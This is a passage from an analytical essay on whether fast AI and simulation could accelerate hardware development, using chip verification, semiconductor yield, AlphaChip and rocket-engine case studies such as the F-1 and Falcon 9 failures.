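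The cost of raw materials is the easiest hurdle to check in advance, because a program can look up the price of each element. Two of the three new compounds from the Florida experiment are about 90 percent platinum by weight. They are real discoveries, but platinum is so expensive that they would sell only if they had a very valuable use.

Computer-designed materials have reached products when the designers worked with familiar kinds of material. The American company QuesTek used thermodynamic models to design Ferrium S53, a corrosion-resistant steel, and landing gear made from it flew on a US Air Force training jet in 2010. The models drew on decades of measurements of similar alloys and described how those alloys behave at furnace temperatures, which the crystal databases do not cover. Engineers still had to test the steel for strength, fatigue and corrosion before it could fly.

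## Computer chips, the most simulated of products

Chip design is one of the most favourable cases for simulation. The factory that will make a chip has already built and tested large numbers of transistors, and it gives designers files that describe how each type behaves. Designers also have a strong financial reason to simulate. Each version of a chip needs a set of masks, the patterned plates that project the circuit onto silicon, and Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* puts the cost of a set at tens of millions of dollars for a 3-nanometre process.

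### From a transistor to a finished design

Engineers simulate a processor with a different simulator at each scale, because nobody could simulate its billions of transistors by following the electrons in each one. Each simulator treats the results from the scale below as simple parts.

At the smallest scale, a program calculates how electrons move through one transistor, which is a switch for electric current. The factory then makes test transistors, measures their current at many voltages and temperatures, and fits a set of formulas, called a compact model, to the results. The model can have hundreds of adjustable parameters. The designer's later calculations all use this model, so they depend on measurements of real silicon.

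A circuit simulator uses the compact model to predict how a few transistors behave when they form a gate, a circuit that performs one logical operation. The best-known simulator, SPICE, came from the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s. At each point in the circuit it solves an equation of the form

C dV/dt = I_in − I_out

where V is the voltage, C is the capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt), and the currents come from the compact model. Engineers run this calculation for each type of gate at various temperatures, supply voltages and loads, and store the delays in a table.

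The designer of the adder can then ignore voltages. A logic simulator treats each gate as a rule for turning ones and zeros into other ones and zeros, and a timing program adds up the delays from the table. Suppose the processor runs at 2 gigahertz, which gives the adder 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per clock cycle. If the slowest path goes through 20 gates that take 20 picoseconds each, and the wires add another 60, the sum arrives after 460 picoseconds. Even if every delay were 5 percent longer than predicted, it would still arrive in time.

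Gates also remove small errors. With a supply of 0.7 volts, a gate might treat any input below 0.2 volts as a zero and pass on a voltage very close to zero, so noise does not build up from one gate to the next. Chip designers already have this tolerance for error in billions of parts at once, and designers of molecular machines would like something similar.

At the largest scale, engineers describe the whole processor in a language such as Verilog and simulate it one clock cycle at a time. This is slow on ordinary computers, so they also load the design into special machines called emulators and into reprogrammable chips called FPGAs. According to *Hardwaregestützte Verifizierung von Siemens validiert die AGI-CPU von Arm*, a press release about a new Arm processor, FPGA prototypes let software teams start work months before the real chip exists.

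Other programs then place each gate and route the wires between them. Engineers recalculate the delays with the actual wire lengths, check the layout against the factory's rules, and submit it, a step called tape-out. The factory makes the masks and starts processing wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the chip.

### How often the first version works

A "spin" is one manufactured version of a design. First-silicon success means a project needed only one spin before production. Figures for the success rate usually come from a survey that the Wilson Research Group conducts for Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software.

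Siemens (2021) reported a rate of about 32 percent for 2020. Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* put it at about 24 percent, compared with about 30 percent over the previous twenty years. The widely quoted figure of 14 percent for 2024 matches the survey, but Siemens has since published a much lower figure for 2026.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Source of participants |
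|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 32% | industry lists |
| 2022 | about 24% | industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | sample provider |

The last column comes from Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, which warns against comparing exact values from before and after the survey method changed in 2024. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* conflicts with that paper's account of the change, because it describes the 2024 sample as drawn from industry lists. If the methodology paper is right, some of the drop between 2022 and 2024 may come from surveying different people. The drops before 2022 and after 2024 each happened under a single method.

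The 2026 figure also rests on few successes. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on the kinds of chip in the table, so 5 percent is 16 people. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips.

When a project needs a second spin, the first chip may still run most software correctly but have one faulty block, or it may use too much power. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of design software, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that has already budgeted for a second version has less reason to perfect the first. The survey therefore shows that very few teams now go from simulation to production without first learning something from a manufactured chip, but not that simulation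 fails 95 percent of the time.

### Why chips fail when their parts are well modelled

Logic and functional flaws are still the most common reason for a respin. The transistors may behave exactly as the model predicts, but the designers have specified the wrong circuit. A famous example is Intel's 1994 Pentium processor, which occasionally gave slightly wrong answers because its division table was missing some entries. Intel estimated that the error would occur once in nine billion random divisions, and set aside $475 million to deal with it.

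Engineers cannot find such mistakes by trying every case. Two 64-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years. A processor's behaviour also depends on what it did before, so a fault might appear only if a signal from the keyboard arrives while one part of the memory is full and another part of the chip is entering sleep mode.

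Even the best prototypes cover very little of a chip's working life. Siemens (2026) announced in April that its FPGA system had run trillions of clock cycles of an NVIDIA design within days. The German version of the announcement, *Siemens beschleunigt Verifizierung von KI-Chips mit NVIDIA-Technologie auf Billionen von Zyklen*, gives the figure as several tens of trillions, compared with a few billion at best for ordinary simulation and emulation in a practical amount of time. A finished chip running at 2 gigahertz completes a billion cycles in half a second and ten trillion in 83 minutes. Engineers can therefore test more cases in their first day with a real chip than in weeks with a prototype.

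Mathematical proof offers a way around this. In formal verification, a program proves that a circuit has some property for every possible input. (Chip engineers use "verification" to mean checking a design against its specification, not checking that a simulator solves its equations.) Intel used such proofs much more after the Pentium error. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal and other advanced methods needed fewer respins in the 2024 survey. The teams that use these methods may also be better in other ways, though.

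A fast AI should be very good at functional verification, since finding a logic error takes thought and computing but no laboratory. This could save a lot of time. Participants in the 2026 survey said that verification took 49 percent of project time on average.

A proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down, and the specification itself may be wrong or out of date. Schirrmeister said that 70 percent of respins involved design errors due to changes in the specification. His colleague Arturo Salz put it at over 60 percent in Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*, but he included cases where engineers had misread the specification. These are rough figures from interviews. Customers change their requirements during the years a design takes, and AI software changes faster than the chips that run it. If an AI could finish the design in a week, the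 specification would have much less time to go out of date.

Some faults arise because layers that are simulated separately affect one another. The logic simulator models every gate as if it received its full supply voltage. But when many gates switch at once, the resistance of the power wires lowers the voltage, and the gates slow down. The adder with 40 picoseconds to spare might then fail to finish within its clock cycle. Engineers have programs that calculate this voltage drop, but the result depends on which gates are switching, which in turn depends on the software the chip is running.

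Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* lists voltage drop among the problems that had reduced first-silicon success even as functional flaws became less common. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes a similar problem in whole systems, which may fail when real workloads, power management and safety functions interact, even if each block passes its tests and the software starts up in emulation.

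Analogue circuits have a different weakness, in that a slight mismatch between two transistors can spoil their output. An amplifier for a sensor, for example, has to preserve small differences in voltage, so it cannot clean up its signal as a logic gate does. In 2020 the tuning of analogue circuits contributed to 41 percent of respins. The problem appeared again in 2022, after Siemens had wondered whether the 2020 result was a fluke. Most cases involved older processes, with only about 16 percent at 7 nanometres or below, and nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates had needed a respin for analogue reasons.

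In most of these failures, unlike those in laser fusion or predicted crystals, chip designers knew the relevant physics but didn't work out all its consequences. Faster thinking and more computing can reduce failures of this kind.

### Developing a new manufacturing process

A designer can rely on the factory's files only if the factory already has a working process. To develop a new process, engineers have to find out how to deposit, pattern and etch layers a few atoms to a few hundred atoms thick, hundreds of times, without ruining the layers underneath. They use simulators for this too, but the results depend on details such as the chemistry of a plasma, the condition of a chamber's walls and stray particles that land on the wafer.

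Yield, the share of chips that work, depends heavily on such defects. If they fall at random, a simple estimate is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With one defect per square centimetre, only 37 percent of chips with an area of one square centimetre work. Cutting defects to a tenth of that raises the yield to 90 percent, but a chip of eight square centimetres would still have a yield of only 45 percent. Engineers reduce D by processing wafers, inspecting them, tracing each kind of defect to its cause and changing the process.

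Semiconductor Engineering's *Do Chips Really Work The First Time?* explains that factories discover additional design rules while raising the yield, and that designers may then have to change finished designs. No simulator could have enforced those rules earlier, because nobody knew them.

Intel's 10-nanometre process shows how long this can take, even for a company with plenty of computers and many earlier processes behind it. Intel had planned to produce chips with it around 2016, but poor yields delayed large-scale production until 2019.

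AI can reduce the number of experiments. Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, tested this in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). Engineers and computer algorithms tried to find settings for etching a deep hole while spending as little as possible on test wafers. The best engineer needed $105,000 worth of tests. Algorithms that started without an engineer's guidance usually failed, but when the engineer ran the early tests and an algorithm took over, the cost fell by about half. The etching was simulated, because comparing so many strategies on real wafers would have cost too much. Later AI systems have far more knowledge of chemistry than those algorithms did, so they might not need an engineer to start the process.

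Experiments on complete wafers are also slow. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2021 that making a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, which can have as many as 1,400 steps. Packaging and testing the chips can add another six weeks. At 12 weeks per wafer, engineers who wait for each result before starting the next experiment can run about four a year, however fast they think.

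Engineers can shorten the wait in several ways. Wafers spend much of their time queuing for machines, so a factory can move urgent ones to the front. Engineers can also test different settings on different wafers in the same batch, or run only the few steps they want to study. When a finished design has a logic error, they can sometimes correct it by changing only the wiring, which the factory adds last. If the factory has kept some half-finished wafers, it can then produce the new version without starting from bare silicon.

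### The twelvefold example

In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky used chipmaking to think about self-improving AI. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that hardly anything would change, and that if computing power normally doubled every 18 months, it might take 17 or 19 instead. He had never worked at Intel and said he was ready to be corrected.

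If he was right, computing did not limit Intel's progress much in 2008, but it could once the engineers were much faster. Suppose a year of progress in chips consists of eleven months of human thinking and one month of computing that has to finish before the next step can begin. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would reduce the year to a month, so by Amdahl's law, faster thinking could make progress at most twelve times faster.

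The computing time might shrink as well, since each generation of chips makes faster computers, but engineers also use those computers to design bigger chips. If the simulations stayed the same size and computers doubled in speed each round, the rounds would take a month, then half a month, then a quarter, and even an endless series would finish within two months. If each new chip has twice as many gates, simulating one clock cycle takes about twice as much work, which cancels the speedup and keeps each round at one month. If the engineers also need to simulate twice as many cycles, because the software has grown too, the work quadruples. The rounds then take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 months, and by the fifth round the computing alone takes longer than the original year.

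In practice, engineers avoid long waits for chip simulations by buying more computers, writing better programs and simulating fewer details. Most tests of a chip are independent, so a company can run thousands of them side by side. The serial speed of processors has improved slowly since the mid-2000s, yet chips kept getting better, which suggests that no single long calculation was limiting progress. A few tests, such as starting an operating system, consist of steps that must run in order, and extra machines help much less with those.

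The twelvefold limit doesn't include time in the factory. If the year of progress also requires one three-month trip through the factory, the fast AI needs four months and the speed-up is 3. With two trips it needs seven months, and the speed-up is about 1.7. Even if the computing were instantaneous, that would rise only to 2. These numbers are illustrative, because real companies overlap design and manufacture and work on several generations at once. The factory matters more for progress that comes from smaller transistors than for progress that comes from better designs on an existing process.

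Yudkowsky also imagined engineers who ran as software on the chips they were designing. If 18 months of their work doubled the speed of the chips, the next doubling would take nine months of calendar time, and the one after that four and a half. An unlimited number of doublings would take three years in total. He stressed that this was unrealistic. Hanson objected that the model left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. It also assumes that the engineers' robots and sensors speed up as much as their minds do, but faster thinking doesn't make a wafer heat faster in a furnace.

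### Chips designed by AI

The best-known attempt to automate chip design is Google's AlphaChip, described in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, 2021). The program decides where to put a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, which affects how long the wires are. It places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score for the layout based on estimated wire length and crowding. After training on earlier designs, it produced layouts in under six hours that Google judged at least as good as those of its engineers.

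Other researchers disputed this. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that a commercial program and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better. Igor Markov of Synopsys argued that the original paper omitted important details and used weak comparisons. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not let Google's program practise on earlier designs, had given it much less computing power and had stopped its training too soon. Outsiders cannot repeat the original test to settle the matter, because it used confidential Google designs.

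Google has manufactured several generations of its AI chips with AlphaChip layouts, so the layouts work. The company reports that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one chip, 15 in the next and 25 in a third, with wires 3 to 6 percent shorter than in the engineers' versions. But design software calculates wire length from the layout. Google has not published measurements of two manufactured chips that differ only in whether AlphaChip or engineers placed the blocks. Such a comparison would show how much AlphaChip improves speed or power use.

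Some other projects have made and tested chips. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), by Shuyao Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a program that worked out the logic of a simple processor in five hours from examples of the outputs it should give. The manufactured chip ran the Linux operating system about as fast as an Intel processor from 1991. Five hours is about 0.25% of the 12 weeks that an average wafer spends in a factory, so designing the processor faster would barely have changed when the chip arrived.

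Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues (2024), at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, used AI to design analogue radio circuits, whose behaviour depends on the exact shape of the metal. They trained a surrogate model on a slow electromagnetic simulator, then used it to search for shapes that a human designer would be unlikely to draw. They had amplifiers built from the designs and measured them. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that human designers still had to correct some of the program's mistakes.

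By 2026, AI agents could carry out much more of the process. The start-up Verkor reported in *Design Conductor* (2026) that its agent had turned a 219-word description of a small processor into a complete layout in 12 hours without human help. According to timing software, the design should run at 1.48 gigahertz. This speed is only a calculation, because Verkor used a model of a 7-nanometre process that universities developed for research and no factory runs.

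AI has also become common in ordinary chip projects. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 percent of the 2026 participants said they used AI or machine learning for verification beyond a trial, but only 9 percent described it as broadly integrated. They used it most often to find the causes of errors and write tests. In the same survey, first-silicon success fell to its lowest recorded level. Designs became more complicated at the same time, so the drop does not show that the tools are useless, but they have not yet kept up with the added complexity.

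In October 2025, when OpenAI was designing its own chip with Broadcom, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AI had made parts of the chip considerably smaller. He said the changes were usually already on the engineers' list, but the engineers would have needed another month to reach them.

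## Rocket engines and other hardware designed by software

Chip designers start from transistors that a factory has already measured, but rocket designers have no comparable measurements for burning fuel, which can behave differently in every new chamber. In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee uses rockets to argue that engineers can only simulate the failures they already know about. He points out that building and launching a rocket takes thousands of steps, and a single mistake can destroy it. Someone might order a part that can't withstand extreme temperatures, or leave a step off the pre-launch checklist.

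In June 2015, SpaceX lost a Falcon 9 rocket to a failure much like Lee's first example. A steel strut holding a helium bottle inside an oxygen tank snapped at about a fifth of its rated load. NASA reviewers later criticised the company for using an industrial-grade part at such low temperatures without enough testing. A simulation that took the strut's strength from its rating would have shown the rocket to be safe.

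Two other cases test Lee's argument more closely. Engineers on the F-1, which launched the Apollo astronauts, knew about the failure that threatened the engine but could not calculate it. The failure that destroyed another Falcon 9 in 2016 seems to have surprised everyone.

### Combustion instability in the F-1

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. Each burned about 2.5 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. The propellants entered the chamber through the injector, a metal plate a metre across with many small holes. Jets from neighbouring holes collided and broke up into drops, which evaporated and burned.

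Burning can amplify a sound wave. If the pressure rises at one point and the propellants there burn faster as a result, the extra heat raises the pressure further. This effect, called combustion instability, produced waves in the F-1 rocket engine that ran round the chamber about 500 times a second. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reconstructs the engine's development from its test records. In 44 full-scale tests between January 1959 and May 1960, instability began spontaneously 20 times. The pressure swings were larger than the average pressure in the chamber, and they burned the injector every time.

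Designers had already solved this instability in a smaller engine, the E-1, at up to 300,000 pounds of thrust. They based the first F-1 injectors on that experience, but the instability returned in early F-1 tests at a million pounds.

In October 1962 an all-out effort called Project First began. Its engineers set off a powder charge of less than a gram inside the chamber during a firing, which roughly doubled the pressure for an instant, and timed how long the engine took to settle. The engine did not settle with any of the first three injectors.

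Theory and small-scale experiments helped the engineers decide what to try. Research at Princeton suggested that the spinning wave depended on burning close to the injector, so they tried to move the burning further away. They enlarged the fuel holes, which slowed the fuel and produced bigger drops that took longer to evaporate. With holes of 7.1 millimetres instead of 4.0, one injector recovered in an average of 420 milliseconds, and with holes of 8.9 millimetres it recovered in 200. But the standard deviations were 368 and 150 milliseconds, so the engineers could learn little from a single firing about whether a change had worked.

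The engineers also fitted baffles, metal fins that divided the face of the injector into compartments. No injector without baffles recovered from a bomb. The most effective later change, tilting the nearest oxygen jets away from the baffles, cut the recovery time from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13.

Some of the changes caused new problems. Enlarging the fuel holes caused irregular pressure surges, which the engineers traced mainly to the extra fuel they sprayed along the chamber wall to cool it. When they cut this fuel from 10.9 to 4.6 percent of the total, the surges became much rarer. A weak 500-hertz "buzz" also appeared, and they never fully explained it. They had only hypotheses about why the baffles worked, and adding compartments did not consistently shorten the recovery time.

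The F-1 went through about 3,200 full-scale tests, about 2,000 of them under Project First. The final injector met the required recovery time of 45 milliseconds, and the engine qualified for crewed flight in September 1966. According to NASA, 65 F-1 engines then flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without any instability.

This case gives Lee only partial support. The engineers knew from the start which failure they were looking for, so they would have simulated it if they had known how. Their problem was more like the one at NIF, where the equations were known but the grid was too coarse to resolve the physics.

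Computers are far more powerful now, but the calculation is still enormous. Suppose a programmer wants to follow every drop through one bomb test, in a chamber a metre wide and a metre long. The drops were around 0.3 millimetres across, so a grid with ten cells across each drop needs about 30 trillion cells. A sound wave crosses a cell in about 25 billionths of a second, so simulating 45 milliseconds takes nearly two million time steps. If each cell needs 10,000 operations per step, a computer that performs 10¹⁷ useful operations a second would take about two months to simulate one test, whereas Project First averaged more than one full-scale test a day.

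Coarser simulations replace individual drops with approximate formulas and run much faster, but engineers must check those formulas against real engines. Oefelein and Yang wrote in 1993 that full-scale test data were still the largest and most reliable source of information for designing better engines.

Engineers still find oscillations on the test stand. The Exploration Company, a European space firm, recently tested a preburner, the small combustion chamber whose gas drives an engine's pumps. The company's engineers got rid of early low-frequency oscillations during 16 firings in four configurations, according to Universe Magazine's *European response to Raptor*.

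### Oxygen trapped in a Falcon 9's helium tank

On 1 September 2016, a Falcon 9 exploded on the pad at Cape Canaveral while SpaceX was loading it with propellant, destroying the satellite on board. The first abnormal reading came 93 milliseconds before the loss of the second stage.

A Falcon 9 carries cold helium in pressure vessels inside its liquid oxygen tanks to keep the tanks at pressure. Each vessel is an aluminium liner wrapped in carbon fibre. SpaceRef's *SpaceX Anomaly Update 2 January 2017* (2017) reproduces SpaceX's findings. The liners of recovered vessels had buckled, leaving gaps under the carbon. Liquid oxygen could collect in a gap and become trapped as the vessel filled with helium. A breaking fibre or friction could then ignite the carbon. The helium was also cold enough to freeze the oxygen, which made both trapping and friction more likely.

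Engineers already knew most of the individual facts. Carbon burns in oxygen, and oxygen freezes at −219°C, while helium remains a gas down to −269°C. Aluminium shrinks much more than carbon fibre when cooled. An expert interviewed in The Planetary Society's *SpaceX is ready to fly rockets again* (2017) suggested this difference in shrinkage as a reason for the buckling, though she had only public information to work from.

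The combination appears to have been new. CompositesWorld reports that SpaceX had begun loading colder, denser oxygen in 2016. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said nobody in the history of rocketry had encountered this failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX says failure of helium storage tank caused September rocket explosion* (2017). He had an interest in calling the accident unforeseeable, but the length of the investigation suggests that the cause was hard to identify.

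The investigators had more than 3,000 channels of video and telemetry. Because the rocket was on the ground, they also had debris and footage from nearby cameras. They worked through a fault tree, a diagram that branches back from the failure to its possible causes. By late October they suspected one of the three helium vessels in the tank, according to NASA Watch's *SpaceX AMOS-6 Anomaly Update 28 October 2016* (2016). They were also running tests in Texas to recreate the conditions, according to SpaceRef's *SpaceX AMOS-6 Anomaly Update 28 October 2016* (2016). These and later tests helped rule out simpler explanations by showing, for example, that buckles alone did not burst a vessel.

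After four months the investigators still had several credible causes, but all of them involved oxygen collecting in the buckles, so SpaceX could prevent the failure without knowing exactly what had started the fire. It switched to warmer helium and returned to a loading procedure based on more than 700 successful loads. It also planned to redesign the vessels so they would not buckle. The 700 loads alone could not rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.4 percent, so the explanation for the fire was another important reason to trust the old procedure.

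This accident fits Lee's argument well. The published findings do not describe the models SpaceX used before the explosion, but a standard stress calculation treats the carbon wrapping as a solid and the surrounding oxygen as a pressure on its surface. That calculation cannot predict a fire, however many different loads an engineer tries.

### Listing failures in advance

A better reasoner might have predicted the fire, since it involved no new physics. Somebody only had to ask what would happen to liquid oxygen under the wrapping when the helium was colder than oxygen's freezing point. A mind that thinks much faster than a person has time to ask many more questions like this.

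Suppose a rocket has a thousand parts and operating conditions that matter, and that any three of them together might cause a failure. That gives about 166 million combinations to check. A person who spent a minute on each would need 316 years working without a break, while a mind a million times faster would need less than three hours.

It is hard to know which possible failures to take seriously. If one combination in 10,000 looks dangerous, the fast mind has about 16,600 possible failures to address, each by calculation, testing or a design change.

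SpaceX had this difficulty with a much shorter list. In March 2007 the second flight of Falcon 1, its first rocket, failed because liquid oxygen sloshed in the upper stage's tank and sent the stage out of control. Lee gives sloshing as an example of a failure that engineers might forget to simulate, but Musk later said that it was eleventh on SpaceX's list of risks, just below the ten that got the most attention. He wrote after the flight that in simulations the steering system had damped the slosh. The simulations had left out a bump between the two stages as they separated, and the hard turn the upper stage then made to get back on course.

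A designer can also add margin against failures that nobody has listed. The F-1's bomb tests did this well by requiring the engine to recover from a sudden pressure change about as large as the normal chamber pressure. The engineers did not need to know whether a real disturbance would come from a pump, a bubble in the fuel or something nobody had considered. An early version with baffles got about 3 percent less thrust from each kilogram of propellant than one without, although later improvements more than made up the loss.

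The F-1's engineers could only find out whether it had enough margin by firing it. A designer also has to choose the right kind of margin. Making the Falcon 9's helium vessels twice as strong would not have stopped oxygen from collecting under their carbon wrapping. An all-metal vessel would have avoided this, but it would have been heavier, and rockets have little weight to spare.

A designer who expects surprises can also keep dangerous parts apart, for example by putting the helium outside the oxygen tank. She gives up some performance to have fewer interactions to worry about, like the chemists who chose molecules that were easy to predict. A fast thinker could probably find many more such trade-offs than human engineers do, which seems a better answer to Lee than a longer list of failures.

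### Noyron's rocket engines

The Dubai company LEAP 71's Noyron software designs rocket engines. It is closer to an engineering handbook turned into a program than to an AI, though press reports often call it one. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines* reports that Noyron combines physical laws, engineering principles, manufacturing limits and feedback from tests. An engineer enters performance targets, and Noyron calculates the shape of a part that is ready to make.

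Most of the information below comes from LEAP 71 and its partners. In June 2024, the company fired its first Noyron engine, which was made of copper and burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* says the engine worked on the first try and produced 5 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*, by Airborne Engineering, which owns the British test site, confirms the thrust and a long burn.

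That December the company tested four engines in four days, according to 3D ADEPT's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests 3D printed aerospike engine*. One was an aerospike, which has a central spike instead of the usual bell-shaped nozzle. Aerospikes can work well at a wide range of altitudes but are very hard to build and cool. LEAP 71 planned to use the test data to adjust Noyron.

LEAP 71 then tested two methane engines of 20 kN each, one with a bell nozzle and one an aerospike. *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines* reports that the company went from specifications to the first firing in less than three weeks. The bell engine ran steadily at its intended thrust, with a combustion efficiency above 93 percent. The aerospike reached its intended pressure, but the company fired it only once because of problems starting it. LEAP 71 said that the measured temperatures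 and pressures were within the expected ranges, and that it would use the results to improve how the engines start and shut down.

The company told Davies, of the trade magazine TCT, that Noyron now produced kerosene engines that were right first time and was "close to" doing the same for methane. These announcements are a poor basis for estimating a success rate because the company chooses which tests to publicise.

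3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* says that Noyron generated the two engines without direct human design input. People still wrote the program, chose the specifications, and did nearly all the physical work. Fraunhofer ILT's *AI-engineered, additively manufactured copper aerospike engine* describes how one company printed the 2024 aerospike, another removed the loose metal powder, and Fraunhofer, a German research institute, heat-treated the copper to give it the right strength and conductivity.

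Noyron's results are good evidence that software can do routine engine design very quickly. They are weaker evidence on whether simulation can replace testing, because the program draws on decades of other people's engine tests as well as LEAP 71's own. The company says it fired a Noyron engine about once every four weeks for 18 months. Its co-founder Lin Kayser said such tests "generate crucial data that can only be obtained in the real world". The Exploration Company, which has licensed Noyron for five years, will put every resulting design through its usual checks and tests.

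The methane engines are also small. Their thrust of 20 kN is about 0.3 percent of an F-1's, and small chambers are generally less prone to combustion instability. LEAP 71 has since had a 200 kN aerospike printed and plans engines of 2,000 kN. Aspire Space (2026), which wants to use the 200 kN engine in a reusable spacecraft, announced in March that it would be fired later in the year. That will test Noyron harder, since a roughly threefold increase in thrust was enough to bring instability back in the F-1. The test would be even more convincing if LEAP 71 published its predictions beforehand and, as Project First did, disturbed the engine with a small bomb.

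Faster design would not get the large engine built much sooner. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine*, printing took 289 continuous hours, or about 12 days. If generating the design took a full day, an instant design would shorten the 13-day total by about 8 percent, and by a smaller share once the work after printing is included.

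### AI agents that run simulators

Noyron can only apply rules people have written into it, whereas an agent based on a large language model could, in principle, learn to use any simulator that has a manual. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes agents that plan and run calculations from self-driving laboratories, which also choose and carry out physical experiments. King argues that AI can already automate the individual parts of scientific work and the main problem now is to combine them.

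The published tests of agents that use engineering simulators are encouraging but limited. *Foam-Agent* (Ling Yue and colleagues, 2025) sets up and runs airflow and other fluid simulations from a description in plain English. It succeeded in 88 percent of 110 tasks, compared with about 55 percent for an earlier agent. The tasks resembled the tutorial cases that come with the simulator, so the agent had more good examples to copy than there would be for a new engine.

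*FEABench* (2025), by Nayantara Mudur and colleagues, tested language models on a commercial program that calculates stresses, heat flow and other physical effects. The best method produced executable commands 88 percent of the time. But a command can run and still describe the wrong problem. If an agent clamps a bracket at the wrong end, the program will calculate the stresses without reporting an error. Models also sometimes invented names for the program's features, but these mistakes are much easier to catch because the command fails.

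Designing something is harder than running a simulation someone else specified. In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), Toby Simonds asked language models to design amateur rockets that would reach a given altitude or land at a given spot. The models had a lot of rocketry knowledge, but they were poor at using simulation results to improve their designs and did worse than human experts. Simonds then trained a much smaller model by rewarding it for good simulated flights, and it outperformed both the larger models and the experts.

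The small model's success shows how much practice in a simulator can help. But Simonds scored it in the same kind of simulator it had trained in, so the result does not show how real rockets built from its designs would fly. As with the evolved designs, some of its advantage might come from errors in the simulator. A fair test would be to build the model's best rockets and the experts' best, and launch them on the same day.

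All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Agents could save engineers a lot of preparation time even if they never invented a design. They could also repeat a calculation with different assumptions, which a busy engineer may not have time to do. An agent could even suggest that oxygen might get under the wrapping of a helium vessel, but it would have to think of that possibility without help from the simulator.

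### Cheap prototypes and long analysis

SpaceX developed Falcon 1 by building rockets early, letting them fail and fixing what went wrong, whereas some teams analyse a design for years before they build it. The first flight, in 2006, ended in a fire caused by a fuel leak, and the second failed because propellant sloshed in its tank. On the third, in August 2008, the first stage kept producing a little thrust after its engine shut down and ran into the second stage. Engineers had not noticed this thrust in ground tests, because the leftover pressure in the engine was lower than that of the surrounding air. They lengthened the wait before separation, and the fourth rocket reached orbit eight weeks after the third failed.

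The third flight shows that a ground test can also leave out something important, and that engineers can fix a problem quickly once they understand it and have another rocket ready.

A simple example shows how fast simulation would affect the two approaches. Suppose a design has 20 serious flaws. Two years of human analysis would find 15 of them, and each remaining flaw takes one prototype to discover and fix. A costly prototype takes six months to build and test, and a cheap one takes a month.

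| Approach | Analysis | Prototypes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly prototypes, human analysis | 24 months | 5, taking 30 months | 54 months |
| Costly prototypes, instant analysis | none | 5, taking 30 months | 30 months |
| Cheap prototypes, no analysis | none | 20, taking 20 months | 20 months |
| Cheap prototypes, instant analysis | none | 5, taking 5 months | 5 months |

Instant analysis makes the team with costly prototypes 1.8 times faster and the team with cheap prototypes four times faster. At human speed, the team with cheap prototypes was right to skip the analysis, because it would have taken two years and saved only 15 months of testing. The gain depends on how many flaws the simulator can reveal. If it finds only 5 of the 20 flaws, the team with cheap prototypes still needs 15 months.

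Rocket engines suit rapid testing because each firing is short. The Exploration Company (2026) reports that it fired its Huracan engine 26 times in seven weeks, adjusting its approach after each test. The engine burned for a total of 375 seconds, about one second in every 11,000 of that period. Even the final version of the F-1 ran for only about 17 hours in 703 engine tests. The rest of the time went on work such as preparing hardware, checking data and making changes, much of which could go faster with good robots and a fast AI to direct them. In the speed-up formula, *k* could therefore be quite high for engines, and higher than for a battery that must be charged a thousand times.

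Teams can work this way only if they can accept losing prototypes. The satellite that burned with the Falcon 9 in 2016 belonged to a customer, and Apollo's engineers could not use crewed launches to find out whether the F-1 was stable. They could test the engine by itself on the ground, but a failure that appears only in a complete rocket in flight, like the bump between Falcon 1's stages, means losing a rocket each time.

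## Estimates of how much faster research and development could run

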